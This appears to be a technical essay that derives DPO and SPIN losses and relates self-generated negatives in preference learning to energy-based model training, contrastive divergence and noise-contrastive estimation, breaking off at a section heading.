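# When preference learning with self-generated negatives reduces to imitation

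## Learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons

Preference learning methods train a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Developers usually apply them after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce demonstrations (example responses written by a person or a stronger model). Some preference learning methods build the pairs from demonstrations alone, without anyone comparing the two responses. The demonstration serves as the preferred response, and the rejected one is a self-generated negative, meaning a sample from the model being trained or from a recent copy of it.

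Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, print one such pair. The prompt is a question about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The demonstration begins with an admission that current data are missing, then names buses as the historical favourite and mentions trains and taxis. The model had already gone through SFT on the same dataset, and its own answer consists of figures: 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the figures are invented. (They call the demonstrations human, although the dataset, UltraChat200k, consists of dialogues that OpenAI's models produced.)

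The demonstration is probably the better answer here, but the procedure would have marked the model's answer as worse whatever it contained, as it does for every prompt in the set. Anyone with the demonstrations and the model can produce all of these pairs without a judge. It is therefore unclear what the model's answer adds to the demonstration. To find out, we need to examine the loss function, which determines how each pair changes the model.

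### What supervised fine-tuning aims at

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Summed over every possible response, these probabilities come to one, which makes the model a normalised distribution. Probability is therefore a fixed budget. Training that raises one response has to lower others, including responses that appear nowhere in the training data.

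SFT raises the log-probability of demonstrations. Write $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution that produced them, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation. It has a second reading in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

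$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log p(y)-\log q(y)\big].$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Setting $p=p_{\text{data}}$ and $q=\pi_\theta$ gives

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)+\text{a constant}.$$

The constant is the entropy of the demonstrations, which does not depend on the model. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore the same problem as minimising the divergence from data to model, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) also notes. SFT is imitation in the exact sense that it trains the model to match the distribution that produced the demonstrations, including its faults.

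The order of the two arguments matters because the expectation runs over demonstrations. The loss heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something a demonstrator wrote, but only mildly penalizes it for giving some probability to outputs no demonstrator would write. For example, if a model puts a tenth of its probability on nonsense and otherwise matches the data perfectly, the divergence is only $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$.

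### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison is a pair of responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. Whatever supplies the label is the judge: a person, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) or an automatic checker. The usual link between labels and quality is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

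$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of one gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it a 95% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

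The model also rules out cycles, which groups of judges can easily produce. Zeng and colleagues construct three judges, each with a consistent ranking of three answers. Two of the judges prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first, so no reward function fits their pooled votes.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward to comparisons and then train the language model to earn it. Pure maximisation goes wrong. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, and that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A learned reward also contains errors, which training can exploit, as the textbook treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*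 (2026) stresses. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the model as SFT left it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This divergence averages over the trained model's own samples, whereas the one in SFT averages over the demonstrations. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference model.

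This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This follows because the objective can be written in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is maximized when $\pi=\pi^*$. The solution is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

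The obstacle is the normalising constant $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, which has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Llama 3 uses, there are more than $10^{510}$ responses of a hundred tokens.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without it. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the last equation for the reward:

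$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term drops out on subtraction. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and maximum likelihood on the labels gives

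$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely than under the reference model, and negative for those it has made less likely. β now scales these log-ratios; Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

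The gradient shows what one pair does to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

Gradient descent steps against this direction, so the positive term, which contains $y_w$, raises the probability of the preferred response, and the negative term, which contains $y_l$, lowers the probability of the rejected one. Both terms have the same weight $w$, which depends on how badly the implicit reward currently orders the pair. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and $w$ is one half for every pair. With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.12 when the preferred response's log-ratio is 20 higher than the rejected one's, and 0.88 when it is 20 lower.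 Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

The positive term is the SFT gradient on the preferred response, scaled by $\beta w$. Any difference between DPO and SFT on the preferred responses must therefore come from the weight $w$ or the negative term. When $y_w$ is a demonstration and $y_l$ is the model's own output, the Southampton question is about how $w$ and the negative term behave.

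### Three kinds of pair

The DPO loss has no term for who wrote the two responses or how one came to be preferred. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit for alignment training, gives an identical loss for SPIN, the self-play method behind the Southampton example. SPIN and DPO differ in the pairs they use, and three kinds of pairs are common.

| Kind of pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | What decides the label |
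|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pair | A demonstration | A self-generated negative | Authorship |
| Judged on-policy pair | A sample from the current model | Another sample from the current model | A judge |
| Borrowed pair | Another model's response | Another model's response | A judge, or a fixed ranking of the source models |

In a demonstration pair, the model's output is labeled as rejected even when it is better than the demonstration. In a judged on-policy pair, both responses come from the same distribution, so authorship cannot predict the label, and all the label's information comes from the judge. Borrowed pairs are usually judged too, but they may contain responses that the model in training would hardly ever produce.

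Whether a response is on-policy depends on the model being trained, and changes as the model does. Strictly speaking, a sample is on-policy only at the training step whose model generated it, and a negative from an earlier copy is stale. The basic DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model before training starts, so they are on-policy for the first step and less so afterwards. The original DPO experiments used both self-generated responses and responses from another model. To train a model to write positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings from their own SFT model and ranked them with a classifier. For dialogue, they used a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, with responses from a large model whose identity they did not know.

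Some datasets combine demonstrations with comparisons. In the dataset that *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes, experts wrote the accepted response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs, and several models generated the rejected responses. The expert-written responses are demonstrations, but the rejected ones are self-generated only if the developer is training one of the models that produced them.

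The distinction affects results. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sort preference data by the source of the responses and by the labelling rule, and train the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO on each type. They mainly measure the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 baseline. The model started at 14.2%. Training on its own samples, ranked by a reward model, raised the win rate to 22.8%. Training on pairs of responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, ranked by the same reward model, raised it to 20.0%. When the researchers kept the same pairs but always marked the Gemma response as preferred, the labels changed in about 30% of pairs and the win rate fell to 10.3%, below the starting point.

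Huang and Goyal place SPIN in the fixed-label category, which is reasonable because the demonstration always wins. But their fixed-label experiment used two outside models, with no demonstrations or self-generated negatives, so that last figure is evidence about borrowed pairs with crude labels rather than about SPIN. The size of the damage also varied. Llama-2-7B-Chat, given the same fixed-label data, rose slightly from 12.6% to 13.3% on this measure.

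The source of the responses can matter even when the labelling procedure stays the same. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, replaced EuroLLM-9B's responses with those of another model, aya-3B, without changing the rest of the training recipe. Gains over the baseline shrank to at most 1.7 points and were often flat or slightly negative, whereas training on the model's own responses had done better in 10 of 14 settings.

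In theory, if labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly and data are unlimited, the optimum of certain preference objectives does not depend on which responses the judge saw, provided every response has some chance of appearing. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that for more general preferences, the choice of responses to compare changes the policy that training produces. The analysis assumes that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, so it covers judged on-policy pairs and many borrowed ones, but not demonstration pairs.

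Much of the confusion about self-generated negatives comes from applying a finding about one kind of pair to another kind because both use the same loss or are called "on-policy". There are three competing views on what these negatives and a judge's labels add to SFT.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive the imitation view for small β, where negatives from the current model cancel in expectation and DPO on demonstration pairs is therefore close to SFT with a KL penalty. Chen, Deng and colleagues defend the view behind SPIN, that contrasting demonstrations with the model's own outputs gets more out of those demonstrations than further SFT can. Zeng and colleagues hold that judged comparisons can lead a model to responses better than any in the demonstrations.

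## How energy-based models learn from their own samples

Long before DPO, researchers trained models by raising the scores of real data and lowering the scores of the model's own samples. For energy-based models, this procedure is exactly maximum likelihood. It resembles a comparison between good and bad examples, but it needs no judge or notion of quality.

An energy-based model gives every outcome $x$ a score $s_\theta(x)$, which can be any real number. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the normalising constant:

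$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{\exp(s_\theta(x))}{Z_\theta},\qquad Z_\theta=\sum_{x'}\exp(s_\theta(x')).$$

The energy is minus the score, so low energy means high probability. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) explains that almost any function can serve as the score, but the sum in $Z_\theta$ usually has too many terms to compute. Language models avoid this problem by normalising one token at a time.

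### The likelihood gradient

The log-probability of an outcome is its score minus $\log Z_\theta$. The gradient of the score is easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\sum_x \exp(s_\theta(x))\,\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)\big].$$

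Differentiating the logarithm gives the factor $1/Z_\theta$, and differentiating each exponential gives back the exponential times the gradient of its score. The exponential divided by $Z_\theta$ is the model's own probability for that outcome, so the whole sum is an average over the model's samples. The log-likelihood gradient over the data is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)\big].$$

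One sample from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the average being subtracted. Each outcome appears among the samples in proportion to its share of the total $Z_\theta$.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with its own adjustable score, and the scores start out equal. The model then gives each outcome a probability of one third. In the data, the outcomes have frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gradient for each score is the outcome's frequency in the data minus its probability under the model:

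$$(0.5,\;0.3,\;0.2)-(0.33,\;0.33,\;0.33)\approx(0.17,\;-0.03,\;-0.13).$$

The middle outcome's score falls even though it makes up 30% of the data, because the model produces it slightly more often than that. A step of size one changes the model's probabilities to about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, and the gradient shrinks to about (0.11, −0.02, −0.09). The gradient reaches zero when the model's probabilities equal the data frequencies.

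Without the model's samples, the gradient would be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at every step, and all three scores would rise forever. After fifty steps of size one, the top score would be 10 higher than the next, making that outcome about 22,000 times as likely as the second. The samples prevent this because an outcome that becomes too likely under the model is also sampled more often, and each sample lowers its score.

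### From Boltzmann machines to contrastive divergence

The Boltzmann machine, a network of two-valued units from the 1980s, has an especially simple version of this gradient. Each unit $x_i$ is either +1 or −1. The score adds up a weight $w_{ij}$ times the product $x_ix_j$ for every pair of units, plus a bias term for each unit. The derivative of the score with respect to $w_{ij}$ is just $x_ix_j$, so the likelihood gradient for that weight is

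$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[x_ix_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[x_ix_j].$$

If two units agree more often in the data than in the model's samples, training increases the weight between them. (Many Boltzmann machines also have hidden units, whose values the data leave open. For these, the data average uses values sampled from the model given the visible units.)

Drawing the samples takes the most computation. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which a sampler starts at some outcome and proposes a long series of random changes, accepting or rejecting each one. Under a common acceptance rule, a change that lowers the score by 2 has probability $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of being accepted. The rule uses only the difference between two scores, so the sampler doesn't need $Z_\theta$. The chain's distribution approaches the model's over time, but this can take many steps, and the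 model changes after every training update. Xu (2022) notes in *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* that, for a Boltzmann machine, the computation per sampling step also grows with the square of the number of units.

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, introduced a cheaper approximation. Contrastive divergence starts each chain at a data example and runs it for only a few steps, often just one. Write $p_k$ for the distribution of outcomes after $k$ steps. The update is then proportional to

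$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_k}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x)\big].$$

If the model matches the data, the chain leaves the distribution unchanged and the expected update is zero. Otherwise the samples start to drift from the data towards the model's distribution, and the update lowers the scores of the outcomes they drift to.

How well contrastive divergence works depends on the chain. If the chain jumps to a fresh model sample with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays where it is, then after one step $p_1$ is 90% the data distribution and 10% the model distribution. The update is then exactly a tenth of the likelihood gradient, which is equivalent to using a smaller learning rate. Real chains make local moves, which can distort the update's direction as well as its size. For example, a model might put half its probability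 on an outcome that never occurs in the data and that the chain can reach only through very improbable intermediate states. The likelihood gradient for that outcome's score is −0.5, but short chains that start at the data almost never reach the outcome, so its contrastive divergence update is close to zero and the model keeps producing it.

Contrastive divergence therefore has a bias that more data cannot remove. According to *Efficient Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models* (2012), training may settle on the wrong parameters or never settle at all, although the method has been fast and effective in practice. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) cites toy examples by David MacKay where the result of training depends on the type of chain. Longer chains generally reduce the bias but increase the variance of the samples, so for a fixed number of samples there should be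 a best chain length. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) adds that starting chains at the data makes more sense late in training, when the model resembles the data, than early on.

Hinton derived the method from a difference between two KL divergences, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k\|p_\theta)$. Both contain $\log Z_\theta$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, much as $\log Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses in DPO. The distribution $p_k$ also depends on the parameters, because the chain's moves depend on the model's scores, but the standard update ignores this. Song and Kingma mention later work that tries to account for this dependence by differentiating through the sampler.

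In deep networks, short chains can produce a model that generates convincing samples but has learned the wrong distribution. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained image models with short chains. These chains produced realistic pictures, but the pictures lost their realism when the chains ran much longer. So the learned scores did not approximate the log-probabilities of the training images, even up to a constant. They eventually trained models whose long-run samples stayed realistic, but this was much harder.

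### Classifying data against noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, found a way to train an unnormalised model without sampling from it. In noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), the developer picks a noise distribution $p_n$ that is easy to sample from and has known probabilities. The training set mixes data with noise, and the model has to tell them apart. If the two are equally common and the model's probabilities are correct, the probability that $x$ came from the data is $p_\theta(x)/(p_\theta(x)+p_n(x))$. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the correct labels:

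$$V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_n(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_n}\left[\log\frac{p_n(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_n(x)}\right].$$

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) learns the log normalizing constant, $\log Z_\theta$, as an extra parameter. Maximum likelihood cannot do this, because shrinking $Z_\theta$ would raise the likelihood of the data without limit. In NCE, a $Z_\theta$ that is too small also raises the probability assigned to the noise, so the classifier mistakes more noise for data and its loss increases. With a flexible enough model and unlimited samples, the best classifier is the one for which $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, whatever the noise distribution, as long as it covers the data.

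The noise does affect how quickly the model learns. The gradient of $V$ is

$$\nabla_\theta V=\sum_x w(x)\,\big(p_{\text{data}}(x)-p_\theta(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_n(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_n(x)},$$

where $p_\theta$ uses the learned value of $\log Z_\theta$. If $w(x)$ were 1 everywhere and the model were correctly normalised, this would be the likelihood gradient. Instead, $w(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "noise". A data example that the classifier already recognises with confidence hardly contributes, as Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen (2023), in *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, explain.

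Suppose the three outcomes from before are among a million possibilities, and the noise is uniform over all of them. The model has already learned that the data contain only those three, but it still gives each a probability of about one third. Its classification is nearly perfect. For each of the three outcomes, $w$ is about 0.000003, so instead of (0.17, −0.03, −0.13) the gradient is about three millionths of that. Learning the frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would improve the classification only slightly, so the gradient hardly pushes the model toward them.

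An older alternative, importance sampling, also uses noise samples but weights each one by $p_\theta(x)/p_n(x)$ to estimate the likelihood gradient. In the million-outcome example, that weight is about 333,000 for the three real outcomes, and noise samples include one of them only about three times in a million draws, so the estimate would be very unstable. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) points out that the corresponding weights in NCE never exceed one, which keeps its gradient stable, though in this example that gradient is still nearly useless.

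Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the same problem the "density chasm" in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*. It arises when the KL divergence between data and noise exceeds tens of nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Images and other high-dimensional data often lie that far from simple noise. A linear reduction in error then requires an exponential increase in sample size.

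### Copying the model into the noise

As one remedy, Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested fitting a preliminary model to the data and using it as the noise. Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, considered the extreme version, in which a fresh copy of the model becomes the noise distribution before every training step. Goodfellow named this procedure self-contrastive estimation and proved that its expected gradient is half the maximum likelihood gradient.

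The proof assumes a normalised model that gives every outcome a positive probability. Let $p_g$ be the copy. The objective is the NCE objective with $p_g$ in place of $p_n$, and only $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters. The part that averages over data contains $\log p_\theta(x)-\log(p_\theta(x)+p_g(x))$. Its derivative, using the identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, is

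$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)-\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_g(x)}=\left(1-\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_g(x)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x).$$

After differentiating, we can substitute $p_g = p_\theta$. The fraction then equals one half, which leaves $\tfrac12\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$.

The part that averages over the copy's samples contains $\log p_g(x)$, which has no derivative because the copy is frozen, minus $\log(p_\theta(x)+p_g(x))$. The same identity gives

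$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+p_g(x)}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]=-\frac12\sum_x p_\theta(x)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=-\frac12\nabla_\theta\sum_x p_\theta(x)=0.$$

The final sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, and the derivative of a constant is zero. Only the data part remains:

$$\nabla_\theta V=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

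Doubling the learning rate removes the factor of one half.

The gradient must be taken with $p_g$ held fixed, before substituting $p_g=p_\theta$, even though the two are equal. If the substitution came first, the classifier would output one half for every $x$, whatever the parameters, and $V$ would be a constant with zero gradient. With the copy held fixed, the gradient measures how the classification would improve if the model moved and the noise stayed where it was.

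This also explains how the gradients can match when the objectives do not. Maximum likelihood maximizes one fixed function, the average log-likelihood, which rises from about −1.10 to −1.03 during training in the three-outcome example. Self-contrastive estimation constructs a new objective at each step, and its gradient matches the likelihood's only at the current parameters. The objective's value there is always $-2\log 2$, or about −1.39, because no classifier can distinguish a model from an exact copy of itself, so the loss stays flat while the model improves.

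If the copy is a few steps old, the match is no longer exact. If the copy still assigns one third to each outcome after the step that moved the model to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, the weights $w$ are about 0.46, 0.51 and 0.54 instead of one half. The optimum of this objective is still the data distribution, but the path towards it changes. Xu trained energy-based image models against frozen copies of themselves and got better images when the copies were refreshed more often.

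The noise term vanishes because the model is normalised. For an energy-based model with a separate parameter for $\log Z_\theta$, the same calculation gives half the average score gradient over the data minus half the average over the model's samples. This is again half the likelihood gradient, but here the average over the samples supplies the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$. In a normalised model, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ already includes that contribution, so its average over the model's samples is zero. The language-model versions of the theorem rely on this.

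*On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (Olmin, Lindqvist et al., 2024) extended the result to other forms of NCE. In ranking NCE, the model has to identify the one data example in a set that also contains $J$ noise samples. It gives each candidate $x$ a probability proportional to $p_\theta(x)/p_n(x)$. With one noise sample, the loss has the same form as the DPO loss with β equal to 1 and the noise distribution as the reference model. If the noise comes from the model itself, all these ratios are equal, and every candidate gets probability $1/(J+1)$. The expected gradient is then $J/(J+1)$ times the likelihood gradient, which is half of it with one noise sample and nine tenths with nine.

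Olmin and colleagues also proved that ranking NCE is a form of one-step contrastive divergence. The two methods had looked unrelated because ranking NCE avoids sampling from the model, which contrastive divergence depends on. The contrastive divergence chain starts at the data example, draws $J$ noise samples and moves to one of the $J+1$ candidates, chosen with the probabilities that ranking NCE assigns them. This move leaves the model's distribution unchanged, as contrastive divergence requires. Averaging over the candidates with these probabilities, instead of picking one at random, gives exactly the ranking NCE gradient.

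### Why a GAN generator is different

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same classification objective, but the model being trained is the generator, which produces the samples. A separate discriminator classifies them. Goodfellow showed that no choice of discriminator makes the standard game lead to maximum likelihood here.

The generator tries to lower the average of $f(x)=\log(1-D(x))$ over its own samples, where $D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that $x$ is real. The gradient is

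$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_g(x)\big].$$

Minimizing the average of $f(x)$ over the generator's samples matches maximum likelihood only if $f(x)$ equals $-p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_g(x)$, up to a constant. The $p_g$ in the denominator then turns the average over samples into an average over data. An optimal discriminator provides the ratio, since its log-odds $a(x)$ equal $\log(p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_g(x))$. Maximum likelihood requires $f=-e^{a}$, but the adversarial game uses $f=-\log(1+e^{a})$. The two are almost equal for obviously fake samples, and both are about −0.007 at $a=-5$. At $a=5$, the game's value is about −5 and the likelihood's is about −148.

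Goodfellow's derivation establishes that the gradients cannot match only for a discriminator that classifies optimally. In the abstract, Goodfellow makes the broader claim that no discriminator could make them match. A discriminator that output $1-\exp(-p_{\text{data}}/p_g)$ would supply the right $f$, but training it to distinguish data from samples would not produce that output.

With an untrained generator, switching to the likelihood value of $f$ would make the gradient's variance too high to use. Nearly all of the generator's samples have a tiny ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, so the gradient would depend on the rare sample that resembles the data. Self-contrastive estimation avoids this problem because it evaluates the model's probabilities on the data directly.

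### Which noise is best

If noise that is too easy to recognise teaches little, the best noise might seem to be the data distribution itself. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018) follows this reasoning by generating noise from the data so that the classification is not too easy. In *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022), Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen tested whether the data distribution is the best noise by calculating the error of the final parameter estimates.

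The Cramér–Rao bound is the lowest mean squared error that an unbiased estimator can achieve, and maximum likelihood attains it as the data grow. When the noise has the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error of noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) is $1+1/\nu$ times this bound, where $\nu$ is the number of noise samples per data point. The error is therefore twice the bound with one noise sample per data point and 1.1 times the bound with ten.

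Other noise can do better. In the limits where the noise distribution is very close to the data distribution or noise samples vastly outnumber data points, the best noise distribution is the data distribution multiplied by a measure of how strongly the log-probability of $x$ responds to the parameters. For example, when estimating the variance $\theta$ of a Gaussian centred on zero, this factor is $|x^2-\theta|$. It is zero at one standard deviation from the centre, where a small change in the variance leaves the log-density unchanged, so noise samples there would be wasted. If the noise must also be Gaussian and there are as many noise points as data points, the best noise variance is 3.84 times that of the data.

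Chehab and colleagues (2023) conclude that the optimal noise may be hard to sample from and that its gain over data-like noise can be modest. They also find that the data distribution is optimal in one case, when the normalising constant is the only unknown.

Olmin and colleagues instead recommend drawing noise from the model's current distribution, because this makes the expected gradient exactly proportional to the likelihood gradient. They tested this with ranking NCE on five-dimensional Gaussians in 20 repeated experiments. Noise from the current model led to the fastest convergence, followed by noise from a learned distribution that tracked the model. Noise from the exact data distribution led to much slower convergence than either. These findings are consistent with the results on estimation error, because Chehab and colleagues study the error after training has converged, in a setting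 where the model can represent the data perfectly, while Olmin and colleagues study the training process. At convergence in that setting, the model and the data have the same distribution, so noise from either one gives the same estimation error.

A third approach keeps the simple noise and gives it more weight. Yu and colleagues multiply the noise part of the objective by a factor $M$, as if there were $M$ times as many noise samples, and adjust the classifier to match. The weight in the gradient becomes

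$$w(x)=\frac{M\,p_n(x)}{p_\theta(x)+M\,p_n(x)},$$

which tends to 1 everywhere as $M$ grows, so the gradient tends to the full likelihood gradient. With $M$ at one million, the weight in the million-outcome example rises from 0.000003 to 0.75.

This calculation assumes exact averages. With $n$ samples, the squared error due to finite $M$ shrinks in proportion to $1/M^2$, but the sampling variance can grow in proportion to $M^2/n$. Yu and colleagues predict that the best $M$ is at most about one to ten times $\sqrt n$, and in their experiments, as predicted, performance is best at an intermediate value. For 10,000 samples, $M$ can be at most about 1,000 under this rule, which would raise the weight in the example to only 0.003, so the method narrows the gap between noise and data without removing it. On standard image benchmarks, Yu and colleagues report image generators that match or beat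 the state of the art with up to half as many training iterations.

### The variance that sampled negatives add

Two procedures can have the same expected gradient but differ in how much their steps vary. In the three-outcome example, the expected gradient for the most common outcome's score is 0.17. If we compute the model's probabilities exactly and draw one data example, the estimate is either 0.67 or −0.33, with a variance of 0.25. If we replace the exact probabilities with one sample from the model, the estimate is 1, 0 or −1. Its mean is still 0.17, but its variance rises to 0.47. Averaging over ten model samples reduces the variance to 0.27.

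Near the end of training, the model's samples vary as much as the data do. An estimate with one data example and $J$ model samples then has $1+1/J$ times the variance of the estimate with exact probabilities. Chehab and colleagues give the same factor for the error of NCE when the noise matches the data.

Variance can also affect where training ends up, because noisy updates can carry parameters towards regions where the noise is weaker, even if the average gradient does not point there. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* quotes Hinton's comparison with sand on a vibrating sheet of tin. The sand collects where the sheet is still, although the average slope is zero everywhere.

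An energy-based model's normalising constant usually can't be computed exactly, so estimating the likelihood gradient requires samples from the model, which add variance. A normalised model can compute the same expected gradient from the data alone. Adding a negative sample from an exact copy of the model leaves that expectation unchanged, apart from a constant factor, and makes each estimate noisier.

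## The view that self-generated negatives amount to imitation

The imitation view starts from the fact that language models are normalised, so the cancellation that Goodfellow proved for copies of a model should apply to them too. If the rejected responses come from the current model, lowering their probability changes nothing on average, so training on demonstration pairs has the same expected effect as SFT. For DPO, this is exactly true at the first step and approximately true for some time afterwards, so how well the view describes DPO depends largely on how good the approximation is.

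### The zero-mean identity

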